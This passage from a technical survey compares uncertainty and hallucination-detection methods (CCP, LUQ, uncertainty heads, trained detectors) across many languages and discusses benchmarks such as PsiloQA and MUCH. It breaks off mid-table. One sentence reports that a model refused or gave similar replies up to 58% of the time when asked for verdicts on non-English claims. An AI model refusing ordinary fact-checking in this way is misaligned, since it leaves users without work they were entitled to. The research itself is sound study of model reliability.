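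These methods would be harder to apply to a model's own answers. Translated questions form natural pairs, but a model's answers may not match across languages, for example if it says "1989" in one and "1991" in the other. Differences in accuracy between languages also affect the average probe scores. Suppose right answers average 1 on the probe's scale and wrong answers average 0, and the model is right 27% of the time in French and 14% in Japanese. The language averages are then 0.27 and 0.14, even if the hidden states are already perfectly aligned. Mean-shifting would add 0.13 to every Japanese score to match the French average, raising confidence in Japanese when it should be lower than in French.

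Alansari and colleagues used another kind of alignment, rescaling features separately for unlabelled English and Arabic answers. They ranked each feature's values within a language, then converted the ranks to positions on the same bell curve. They did this because Arabic token probabilities were lower and more spread out, which distorted the features on the English scale. Their method corrects differences in spread as well as in the average.

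Normalisation isn't enough on its own, since the detectors for SILMA still scored below chance in both directions. It is also unclear how much the normalisation helped, because Alansari and colleagues used it in all their transfer tests between languages, and their ablations removed groups of features instead. In their plots, English and Arabic features overlapped more for Phi-4-mini and Aya, which generally transferred better, than for the Arabic-focused ALLaM and SILMA. This fits the alignment explanation, but it is a visual comparison of a few models that also differ in size and training data.

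## How is a long answer scored claim by claim, and what does each step need from the language?

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single uncertainty score doesn't show which ones to trust. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked six models for biographies. The answers averaged 206 to 307 words, depending on the model, and contained about 36 to 52 separate facts. If each of 50 facts has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, only 36% of answers contain no errors. Rejecting every answer with an error would discard about 48 right facts for every one or two wrong ones.

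Single tokens are too small a unit for scoring. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wrong amount, "$1,699", which takes up four tokens. The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the right answer, so marking them either right or wrong would be arbitrary.

In claim-level scoring, a program splits the answer into factual claims, matches each claim to its tokens, and scores each claim separately. Methods that use only the text can skip the matching. Training or testing a method also requires labeling each claim by checking it against evidence.

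This two-sentence biography in Spanish will serve as an example:

> Marie Curie se casó con Pierre Curie en 1895. Había nacido en Varsovia en 1867.

It means that Marie Curie married Pierre Curie in 1895 and had been born in Warsaw in 1867, which is all true. The second sentence has no stated subject, because Spanish usually drops subject pronouns, and "había nacido" can refer to a man or a woman.

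### Splitting the answer into claims

Most methods ask a language model to do the splitting. Each claim should make sense on its own, so a good result would be:

- Marie Curie se casó con Pierre Curie en 1895. (the marriage)
- Marie Curie nació en Varsovia. (her birthplace)
- Marie Curie nació en 1867. (her year of birth)

The model has to add Marie's name to the last two claims. In English, "she" would rule out Pierre, but the Spanish sentence omits the subject and gives no clue to its gender. If a prompt's worked examples are all in English, they may not show the model how to handle a missing subject.

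Papers differ in the language of the prompt they use to split an answer into claims. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an English instruction to turn each biography into Arabic claims, but used a Chinese prompt for Chinese. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) used Persian prompts for answers to medical questions, so the claims were never in English.

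Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) also translated whole answers from eight languages into English before splitting them, in *Multi-FAct*. The translator then has to choose between "he" and "she". Google Translate did not keep a person's gender consistent throughout a text, so they used GPT-3.5 instead. To test this, they translated English biographies into the other languages and ran them through the whole process. The estimated share of true facts correlated with human judgments at 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 for the English originals. But this test may be too easy, because text translated from English can retain subjects that someone writing in Korean or Spanish would leave out.

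Some methods score whole sentences instead, which avoids this problem but requires finding where sentences end. Full stops don't always mark the end. They can also follow abbreviations, German puts one after the day in a date ("7. November"), and Thai doesn't normally end sentences with one.

The effect of a length filter also depends on the language. Ghassabi and colleagues removed sentences of fewer than 40 characters because these were usually headings or labels. In the Spanish example, their rule would remove the second sentence, which has 33 characters and states two facts. Chinese needs far fewer characters to say the same thing, so the rule could remove many complete statements.

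### Splitting by rule instead of by model

Dentan and colleagues avoid using a language model for this step. A model has to write out every claim, which they say costs at least as much computation as generating the answer. It may also split the same answer differently on different runs, and its claims don't always match the original tokens. Their alternative uses punctuation and stop words, which are common function words such as "in" and "of":

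1. Split the answer into words with a standard word tokeniser, because language models' own tokenisers differ.
2. Start a new claim at each stop word or punctuation mark, unless the word before it was also one.
3. Start a new claim after any word that ends in a full stop.
4. Convert the starting points into positions among the tokens that the model generated.

This gives seven segments for the Spanish example:

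> Marie Curie | se casó | con Pierre Curie | en 1895. | Había nacido | en Varsovia | en 1867.

Splitting all 4,873 answers in the benchmark took 6 seconds, or 0.2% of the time needed to generate them. Every segment is a stretch of the original answer, so matching it to tokens always works. The program also can't assign Marie's birthplace to Pierre, because it adds no names.

However, these segments aren't complete claims. To label "En Varsovia" right or wrong, a person or model still has to work out from the context who was born there. Dentan and colleagues designed the rules for English, French, Spanish and German, which have similar punctuation and stop words. They haven't tested the rules on other languages.

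Even in German, the third rule would split "am 7. November" between the day and the month. Turkish often uses word endings where Spanish uses separate words. "1867'de Varşova'da" means "in Warsaw in 1867" but contains no stop word, so the program would put the place and the year in the same segment.

### Matching claims to tokens

When a model rewrites an answer as claims, scores based on token probabilities require matching each claim to words in the original answer. Fadeeva and colleagues use a second prompt, containing the claim and the sentence it came from, to find the words in that sentence that support the claim. A program then looks up the probabilities of those words.

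This failed for about 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13B, a model tested in English, because ChatGPT either declined to respond or listed words that weren't in the original text. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out of their results. Dropped pronouns could make such failures more common. For the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, ChatGPT might well list "Marie" and "Curie", neither of which is in the second Spanish sentence. It might also list "nació" from the claim instead of "nacido" from the answer.

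Ghassabi and colleagues describe similar difficulties in Persian. Its many word forms and right-to-left script make it harder to find a claim's words in the answer, and one English token may correspond to several Persian ones. They first tried translating an English training set and rematching its claims to the Persian text, but the translations changed some meanings and the matches were sometimes ambiguous. Both problems led to wrong labels on individual tokens. The researchers then built a new data set from Persian answers.

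### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues introduced claim-conditioned probability (CCP) in 2024 to isolate a model's uncertainty about the facts it states, such as which city someone was born in. The model's next-word probabilities also reflect uncertainty about which synonym to use or which fact to mention next, but neither kind makes the answer less likely to be true.

At each position, CCP replaces the word the model chose with each of the ten most likely words in turn. An entailment classifier compares each new version with the original, and the result determines how the alternative counts. The table shows made-up probabilities for the word after "Había nacido en".

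| Next word | Probability | Classifier's verdict | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varsovia | 0.55 | entailment | the chosen word |
| Warszawa | 0.05 | entailment | same city, Polish name |
| París | 0.15 | contradiction | same kind of fact, different answer |
| 1867 | 0.25 | neutral | different kind of fact |

CCP is the probability of words with the same meaning, divided by the probability of all words that give the same kind of fact:

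$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in E \cup D} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}, \qquad U(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} \mathrm{CCP}(x_j)$$

Here $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th alternative at position $j$, $x_{<j}$ is the text before it, $E$ is the set of alternatives labelled as entailment and $D$ is the set labelled as contradiction. $U(C)$ is the uncertainty of claim $C$. In the example, CCP is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. If every other word in the claim has a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.20. Using the plain probability of "Varsovia" would give 0.45, mostly because the model might have mentioned the year first.

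CCP needs a stop-word list for the language to identify function words, which automatically get a value of 1. It must also combine tokens into whole words, which takes more steps when words consist of many tokens.

The entailment classifier matters most. If it wrongly labels "París" as neutral, CCP rises to 1 and the claim looks certain. If it wrongly labels "1867" as a contradiction, CCP falls to 0.60 and the claim's uncertainty doubles to 0.40. A classifier that returned "neutral" for every pair of different words would make all claims look certain, but it would raise semantic entropy.

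Word order could also cause trouble, because CCP normally shows the classifier only the claim's words up to the position being scored. In Turkish, the verb usually comes last, so the classifier may compare "Marie Curie, in Warsaw" with "Marie Curie, in Paris" without seeing the word for "was born". These fragments don't contradict each other, since she lived in both cities.

The context given to the classifier matters in English too. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave it everything in the sentence up to the scored word, instead of only the words matched to the claim, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59. A matching error can therefore affect the classifier's verdict as well as the choice of probabilities. Classifier size hardly mattered in English, where models with 22 million to 350 million parameters all gave an AUROC of 0.65 or 0.66, but it may matter more in languages the classifiers handle badly.

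CCP and other scores based on token probabilities are still the usual baselines, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). In the MUCH benchmark, prepared by Dentan and colleagues for a 2026 conference, CCP had an AUROC of 0.77 over all four languages, and simple token entropy had 0.74. They gave CCP's entailment classifier eight tokens on either side of each scored segment, because the short segments don't make sense alone. This might also help when the verb comes last. But the classifier was optimised only for English, and CCP took 124% as long as generating the answers, whereas token entropy took 0.3%. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 8% on English biographies, excluding the time for extracting and matching claims.

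### Comparing a claim with other answers

LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) checks each sentence of an answer against other sampled answers, as SelfCheckGPT does, and needs no token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues introduced it because long texts on the same subject tend to look alike, which made similarity scores for entire answers too high to be useful.

The original version averages the results into one score for the whole answer. LUQ-Atomic does the same with smaller factual claims, which ChatGPT extracts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison to give each claim its own confidence:

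$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p_e(y_j, s)}{p_e(y_j, s) + p_c(y_j, s)}$$

Here $s$ is the claim, $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the other answers, and $p_e$ and $p_c$ are the classifier's probabilities that an answer entails or contradicts the claim. The uncertainty is $1 - c(s)$.

The formula leaves out the probability of "neutral". Suppose another biography doesn't mention where Marie Curie was born, and the classifier gives 0.97 to neutral, 0.02 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction. The claim about her birthplace gets a confidence of 0.67 from this comparison, although the biography provides no evidence either way. If a classifier works poorly in a language and labels most pairs as neutral, the scores will depend mainly on tiny differences between the entailment and contradiction probabilities.

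LUQ also has the classifier compare each sentence with a whole answer, which may be too long for the classifier to handle. A version called LUQ-Pair compares the sentence with each sentence of the other answer and keeps the best match. But a sentence with a dropped subject is harder to interpret alone. "Había nacido en Varsovia" doesn't name the person born in Warsaw, so the classifier needs context to match it with the claim about Marie.

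In Zhang and colleagues' tests with six models, both variants predicted the share of true facts in English biographies better than the original. LUQ-Atomic did best, but they warn that the test may have favoured it because both LUQ-Atomic and the tool that measured the share of true facts used ChatGPT to extract claims.

Long-form semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues also introduced in 2024, turns each claim into questions. It uses questions because a model asked only to rewrite a sentence may describe a person's family in one version and their profession in another. For the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a language model might write "¿Dónde nació Marie Curie?" ("Where was Marie Curie born?"). The original model answers this question three times, and the program computes semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. If a claim has several questions, the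 program averages their entropies.

A single grouping mistake matters more with four answers than with ten. If the program wrongly separates one of four matching answers, entropy rises from 0 to 0.56, whereas separating one of ten raises it to only 0.33. The language of the question also matters, because asking in English would measure how consistently the model answers in English, even if the original answer was in Spanish.

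Bouchard and colleagues compared these approaches using several models and data sets. Checking each claim directly against the other answers worked as well as or better than more complicated methods, including those that turn claims into questions. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. Direct checking also has fewer language-dependent steps, so it seems a sensible starting point in a new language.

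The version of LUQ in the popular LM-Polygraph library leaves answers whole instead of splitting them into sentences (*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, 2025), so published LUQ results may not be comparable if researchers used different versions.

### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head is a small neural network trained on labelled claims, much as a probe is trained on labelled answers. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) designed one that takes attention weights as input instead of hidden states. These weights determine how much a model uses each earlier token when it processes a new one.

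For each token, the head receives every layer's attention weights to a few previous tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It compresses these numbers and adds a marker showing whether the token belongs to the claim being scored. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, then combines information from across the answer. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens and predicts how likely the claim is to be false. Training the head doesn't change the language model.

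Shelmanov and colleagues chose attention weights because heads that used hidden states soon began to memorise their training data. On English biographies, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a head picks out false claims, was 0.64 for a head that used attention weights and token probabilities and 0.58 for one that used only hidden states.

The head had about 10 million parameters and added 5% to the running time, excluding claim extraction. On a separate test set of biographies by Mistral 7B, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for random scores. It also beat CCP by 10 to 23 points on seven other topics in English. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, so the head could have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

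Heads don't need an entailment classifier, but they depend on the tokeniser. They worked best when given the attention weights to the previous two to five tokens. In English, these tokens usually cover at least one other word. In Amharic, which takes about nine tokens per word with GPT-5's tokeniser, they may all belong to the same word. The head's transformer can still combine information from further back, so it is unclear how much this matters.

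Ghassabi and colleagues trained heads of the same type on Persian medical answers, using attention weights to three previous tokens. Two heads trained for different Persian models both had an AUROC of about 0.78. They tested each head on claims from only 50 answers, and claims from the same answer aren't independent.

Heads also need attention weights, which many fast implementations of language models don't store. Dentan and colleagues left attention-based methods out of their benchmark for this reason. They compared scores based on token probabilities, and Bouchard and colleagues compared methods that use only text, so neither study shows whether a head would beat LUQ.

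### When the evidence is missing

Labeling claims requires a reliable source, usually Wikipedia. FactScore, an automatic labeling tool, supports only English, so Fadeeva and colleagues had people label the claims in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Even in English, FactScore's labels matched people's on only 77 of 100 claims.

Dentan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a summary table from the relevant Wikipedia page and the three passages most similar to the question, each about 120 tokens long. They kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim. They instructed the models to count unverifiable claims as wrong, so a true claim could be mislabeled if the passages didn't mention it. Passages of 120 tokens would contain less evidence in languages that need more tokens per word.

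Shafayat and colleagues measured how the choice of Wikipedia language edition affects the results. They took English biographies that people had checked and replaced the English Wikipedia articles with translated articles from other editions. The estimated share of true facts was nearly correct with English articles and fairly close with French, Spanish and German ones. Errors were larger with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean articles, and longer articles gave smaller errors.

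Combining the articles from all the non-English languages brought the error close to zero. But this doesn't help with a local politician who has only one short article. Relying on English Wikipedia can fail too, since it has no article on many people known mainly in their own region.

Missing evidence can make a good uncertainty score look bad. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true, but Wikipedia covers only 40 of them. The other 40 are labelled "unsupported" along with the 20 false claims, so two thirds of the claims with that label are true. If the gaps are unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.60, according to the formula for random label errors.

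The gaps in Wikipedia probably aren't random. Short articles tend to leave out obscure facts, and models are often less certain about those. An uncertainty score could then look good because it predicts which facts Wikipedia omits, rather than which claims are false.

### A false claim from a true answer

Suppose the model that splits the Spanish biography treats the person named last as the subject of the second sentence. It then outputs the claim "Pierre Curie nació en Varsovia", which is false because he was born in Paris, although the original answer doesn't contain this mistake.

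Suppose also that the original model consistently says that Marie was born in Warsaw and Pierre in Paris. Each method then scores the false claim differently:

| Method | What it uses | Uncertainty | Result in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | other answers, which say Pierre was born in Paris | high | success |
| Long-form semantic entropy | three answers of "París" and the claim's "Varsovia" | 0.56 | success, if true claims score lower |
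| CCP | the original probabilities for "Varsovia" | 0.20 | failure |

LUQ marks the claim as doubtful, and it is false according to Wikipedia. A test would count this as a detected error, but in an application, a Spanish speaker would see a warning next to a true sentence. CCP gives the claim low uncertainty because the original model assigned a fairly high probability to Marie's birthplace. The test would count this as a missed error, even though low uncertainty is appropriate for the sentence the user reads.

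An uncertainty head trained on many such labels could learn to treat a missing subject as a sign of error. To catch the problem, a speaker of the language should compare some of the extracted claims with the original answer before anyone checks them against Wikipedia.

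## How well does scoring by claim or text span work outside English?

In most of the languages tested so far, uncertainty scores identify the wrong parts of an answer better than chance, but detectors given a source text do considerably better. An uncertainty score depends only on the model's behavior, such as its token probabilities. A detector with a source compares the model's answer with a passage that contains the right answer, and an application may not have such a passage. Most of these languages have plenty of text online, and language models supplied most of the labels.

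### Uncertainty scores and trained detectors

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, compared both approaches on PsiloQA, a data set they built in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages. Another 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages, so the data set contains mistakes that models really make. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the reference and the passage, and marked the wrong words. After filtering, about 64,000 answers remained for training and 2,897 for testing. The labelling cost an estimated $535.

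People checked only 100 of the answers, all in English. Using the SemEval contest's measure of character overlap, GPT-4o's markings had a 71% overlap with the combined markings of three annotators, while the annotators' overlap with each other averaged 77%.

The table shows average precision, which summarises how well a score ranks wrong characters above right ones. Focus is an uncertainty method that also uses attention weights to carry uncertainty forward from earlier words. The last column shows results for mmBERT, a multilingual encoder that Rykov and colleagues trained on the whole PsiloQA training set. It takes both the passage and the answer as input.

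| Language | Token probability | CCP | Focus | mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Finnish | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Farsi | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Basque | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| German | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

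The trained encoder, mmBERT, beat the uncertainty methods in all 14 languages. Much of its advantage probably comes from training on thousands of similar examples. Access to the passage doesn't explain the lead on its own, because LettuceDetect, an existing detector trained on English data, also uses the passage but did worse than Focus in every language except Catalan. Multilingual pretraining helped too, since ModernBERT, an encoder pretrained mostly on English text, averaged 0.67 after the same training.

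Average precision rises with the share of text that is wrong, so the higher score for Finnish than for English in the table doesn't show that errors are easier to detect in Finnish. In each of English, Finnish, Hindi and Czech, the three uncertainty methods had exactly the same overlap with GPT-4o's markings, even though they rank characters differently. The most likely explanation is that the best cut-off for each method marked the entire answer as wrong. If so, the overlap equals the average share of wrong text, which would be 46% in English, 53% in Finnish, 43% in Hindi and 34% in Czech. Random scores would have an average precision of about the same value, so Focus would beat chance by 0.18 in English, 0.16 in Finnish, 0.17 in Hindi and 0.10 in Czech. None of the three methods could then usefully mark exact passages in these languages.

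The answering models also differ between languages. Eight models wrote the English answers, but one model wrote all the Arabic answers and another wrote all the German ones. A low score in German may therefore reflect that model more than the language.

### Multilingual training and human labels

Rykov and colleagues also trained a separate copy of mmBERT on each language and compared these copies with the multilingual version on PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM. Mu-SHROOM is the human-labelled test set for the SemEval-2025 contest on finding false passages. It covers the same 14 languages and has 1,902 answers, with about 100 each in Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi and about 150 in each of the others. The table shows averages over the languages.

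| Test set | Measure | Trained on the test language | Trained on all 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | Average precision | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Mu-SHROOM | Average precision | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| | Overlap | 0.46 | 0.57 |

On PsiloQA, multilingual training raised average precision in every language, with some of the largest gains in Spanish (from 0.68 to 0.85) and Basque (from 0.50 to 0.65). But it also gave the encoder far more data: the German-only version was trained on about 1,500 answers and the multilingual version on 64,000. Examples in other languages clearly help when there are few in the target language, but the experiment doesn't show that they help as much as more examples in that language would. It also doesn't test zero-shot transfer, because the multilingual training set included all the test languages.

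Average precision barely changed when the labels came from people, which suggests that GPT-4o's labels are reasonable outside English too. But scores in some languages changed a lot. The multilingual encoder's score fell from 0.85 on PsiloQA to 0.53 on Mu-SHROOM in Spanish, and rose from 0.61 to 0.82 in German. PsiloQA's answers came from the models used in Mu-SHROOM, so the comparison tests the detector on different questions and labels but not on new models.

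Several contest entries relied on knowledge from other models. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes the system that came first in Arabic and Basque, in which one language model marks suspicious passages and three others vote on them. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar group of models that also receive outside information, and a small ablation suggests that this information matters. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025) started from SelfCheckGPT but added external knowledge because the samples alone were too limited. Their system's average overlap was 0.53.

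These systems can find errors that the answering model repeats in every sample. But their success in Basque doesn't show that a model's own uncertainty is informative in Basque.

### An English entailment classifier in four languages

The MUCH benchmark, by Dentan and colleagues, tests only uncertainty methods. It takes its English, French, Spanish and German questions from Mu-SHROOM and adds new answers from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Over all four languages, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had an AUROC of 0.77, SAR 0.75, token entropy 0.74 and plain token probability 0.73. SAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning.

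Dentan and colleagues give the results for each language as curves rather than single numbers. They report that CCP and SAR did poorly outside English, especially in Spanish, even though fewer of the models' answers contained an error in Spanish (53%) than in English (56%), French (64%) or German (69%). They attribute the poor results to the entailment classifier that both methods use, a DeBERTa model trained for English. They didn't try a multilingual classifier, which would have tested this explanation directly.

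PsiloQA's results partly support this. CCP's average precision was 0.03 higher than that of plain token probability in English, but less than 0.01 higher in Spanish, French and German. The largest gain was 0.06, in Arabic, which would be surprising if the entailment classifier were weak in that language, though the two studies may not have used the same classifier. Because CCP takes much longer to run, token entropy looks like the better first choice in a language without a good entailment classifier.

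Even with English included, CCP would be hard to use in practice. At a cut-off that flags 10% of the correct segments, it catches 48% of the incorrect ones. If 80% of its warnings must be correct, it catches less than a quarter of the incorrect segments.

These figures may also be too favourable, because MUCH leaves out answers on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed. This removed 39% of all segments, probably including many of the hardest. The remaining labels look accurate. Two people fluent in all four languages checked 200 answers, and their agreement with the automatic labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.92 between the two people. The answers average only 24.5 tokens, so MUCH provides little evidence about long texts.

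### Uncertainty heads in languages they were not trained on

Shelmanov and colleagues trained an uncertainty head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies only, then tested it on 100 biography questions each in Russian, Chinese and German. GPT-4o extracted and labelled the claims. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims. SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states, and Lookback Lens, which uses the ratio between attention to the prompt and attention to the answer, were also trained on the English biographies.

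| Language | Random scores | Token entropy | CCP | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The head's score is higher in Russian than in English mainly because more of the Russian claims are false. We can adjust for this by dividing the head's lead over random scores by the largest possible lead. This gives (0.46 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or 38%, for English, 36% for Russian, 40% for Chinese and 34% for German, so the head lost very little in the new languages. SAPLMA fell from 24% in English to 13% in Chinese, though it held up in Russian and German. This fits Shelmanov and colleagues' view that attention weights generalise better than hidden states.

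This result is much better than the one Datta and colleagues got when they moved English probes to other languages. But Russian, Chinese and German all have plenty of training text, and the test questions were of the same kind as the head's training questions. Shelmanov and colleagues didn't test a language such as Amharic, where the head's use of only a few previous tokens could be a problem.

### Claims that the model did not write

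Researchers can also use a model to assess claims it did not write. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) give a model a claim, without a source or the original question, and use its internal signals to estimate whether the claim is true. Their own method, INTRA, combines small classifiers from the middle third of the model's layers. They trained it on English claims.

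The study's only test outside English is X-Fact, a collection of short claims written by people in 25 languages, with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. All the study's model-written claims are in English, so it provides no evidence on how well such methods judge model-written claims in other languages. The table shows AUROC for signals from Llama 3.1 8B, except in the GPT-4.1 row.

| Method | X-Fact: people, 25 languages | AVeriTeC: people, English | UHead data: Mistral, English | WildHallucinations: Llama, English |
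|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CCP | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| INTRA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a verdict | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama, asked for a verdict after a web search | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Language does not seem to be the main reason the uncertainty head fails on X-Fact, since the head was already close to chance on English claims written by people. It did well only on claims written by models, which resemble its training data. INTRA, CCP and GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 to 0.14 lower on X-Fact than on the human-written English claims. Language may explain part of that drop, but the two sets also cover different topics.

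Web search almost removed the gap, perhaps partly because it finds the fact-checkers' own articles, which state the verdict. If so, search would help much less with a new claim in Georgian or Tamil.

X-Fact is also small. After removing claims that don't make sense on their own, Vazhentsev and colleagues had 1,131 left, an average of 45 per language. They considered only five languages large enough to analyse separately:

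| Language | Best of five methods | AUROC | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | CCP | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Tamil | Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Indonesian | CCP | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Georgian | INTRA | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Portuguese | Sequence probability | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The third column shows whichever of the five methods did best on these claims, so it looks better than it would on new ones. The averages are low, and they are a safer guide.

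CCP did fairly well in Romanian and Indonesian, but its AUROC over all 25 languages pooled was at most 0.51 with any of the three models tested. A pooled AUROC also compares claims across languages, such as a false Tamil claim with a true Romanian one. If the tokeniser or entailment classifier lowers all Tamil scores, this comparison can come out wrong even when the method ranks claims well within each language. The pooled figures may therefore understate how useful the scores are to someone working in one language.

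When asked for a verdict in words on claims in languages other than English, the model gave refusals or similar replies up to 58% of the time.

### Correcting error rates for an imperfect detector

Detectors can also estimate how often a model is wrong in each language. Multi-FAct (Shafayat and colleagues, 2024) does this by checking biographies in English and eight other languages against Wikipedia. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) extended FactScore to biographies in 19 languages and found that error rates varied, especially between high-resource and low-resource languages. Both approaches treat the checker's judgments as correct, so a checker that makes more mistakes in Bengali than in French can distort the comparison.

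Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tried to correct for this in 30 languages. Their detector compares an answer with a Wikipedia article and flags wrong tokens. They measured its precision $P$ (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and its recall $R$ (the share of wrong tokens that it flags) separately for each language. If the detector flags $H$ of the $N$ tokens in a model's answers, the estimated error rate is

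$$\hat{r} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

Multiplying by $P$ removes the false alarms, and dividing by $R$ adds the errors that the detector missed. Suppose a test text has 200 wrong tokens. The detector flags 250 tokens, of which 150 are wrong, so $P$ is 0.60 and $R$ is 0.75. The formula gives 0.60 × 250 / 0.75 = 200 wrong tokens, the true number.

The correction works less well when the model's real answers contain fewer errors than the test text, because precision then falls. Suppose only 40 of 1,000 tokens are wrong. The same detector flags 30 of these and 120 of the 960 right ones, making 150 in all. With the old precision, the formula gives 120 wrong tokens, three times the true number. A safer version uses the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of right tokens that the detector flags:

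$$\hat{r} = \frac{H/N - f}{R - f}$$

Here $f$ is 100/800, or 0.125, and the estimate is (0.150 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125), or 4%, which is correct. This version still assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in the test and in real use. That is doubtful for Islam and colleagues' detector, because they had GPT-4 insert the errors in their test answers. Annotators thought 47% of the errors they marked were unlikely to fool a reader.

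The training data were synthetic too. Islam and colleagues machine-translated about 30,000 English examples into the 30 languages, which is much cheaper than hiring annotators. They collected human labels in only five languages, for testing. The table shows the detector's F1 score in percent.

| Training data and test labels | German | Chinese | Arabic | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
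| All 30 languages, GPT-4's labels | 89.5 | 69.7 | 82.5 | 89.1 | 86.4 |
| All 30 languages, human labels | 65.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| Test language only, human labels | 58.0 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 60.7 | 66.7 |

The score fell by 11 to 25 points when measured against human labels. Translation explains only part of this drop, because the detector had also learned to recognise how GPT-4 inserts errors. Measuring the loss from translation would require a detector trained on examples originally written in each language. As with PsiloQA, training on all languages together worked better than training on one.

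Islam and colleagues argue that GPT-4's labels are good enough for estimating error rates, because rates based on them correlated at 0.83 with rates based on human labels across 15 combinations of language and model. But both sets of rates use the same number of flagged tokens, so some correlation is guaranteed. All five languages also have plenty of text online.

The estimated rates ranged from 5.8% of tokens in Sindhi to 16.8% in Hebrew and did not correlate with the amount of text available in a language. Sindhi's low rate is surprising because the language has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles. Models may really make fewer errors per token in Sindhi, perhaps because their answers are shorter and simpler, or the detector may miss more errors there than the test with GPT-4's labels suggests.

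Newer work suggests the opposite. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) created MultiWikiQHalluA by having GPT-5-mini insert errors into correct answers in 215 languages. They trained detectors for 30 European languages and used four of these detectors to check whether models' answers agreed with a given passage. The table shows the share of answers in which the detectors flagged at least one token.

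| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Thoresen and Smart didn't correct these rates, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages. Languages that need more tokens also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens at random, it will flag at least one token in 10% of fully correct answers with 10 tokens and in 26% of those with 30. This probably makes the Icelandic figures too high, but it is unclear by how much. On answers with inserted errors, the detectors labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German.

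The two studies measure different things, since one uses open questions and the other gives the model the passage. Neither has human labels in a low-resource language, so they can't show whether models make more errors in such languages.

### Languages, labels and methods compared

| Evidence | Languages | Source of the labels | What the method uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | 14, including Basque | GPT-4o; people checked 100 English answers | uncertainty, or a passage |
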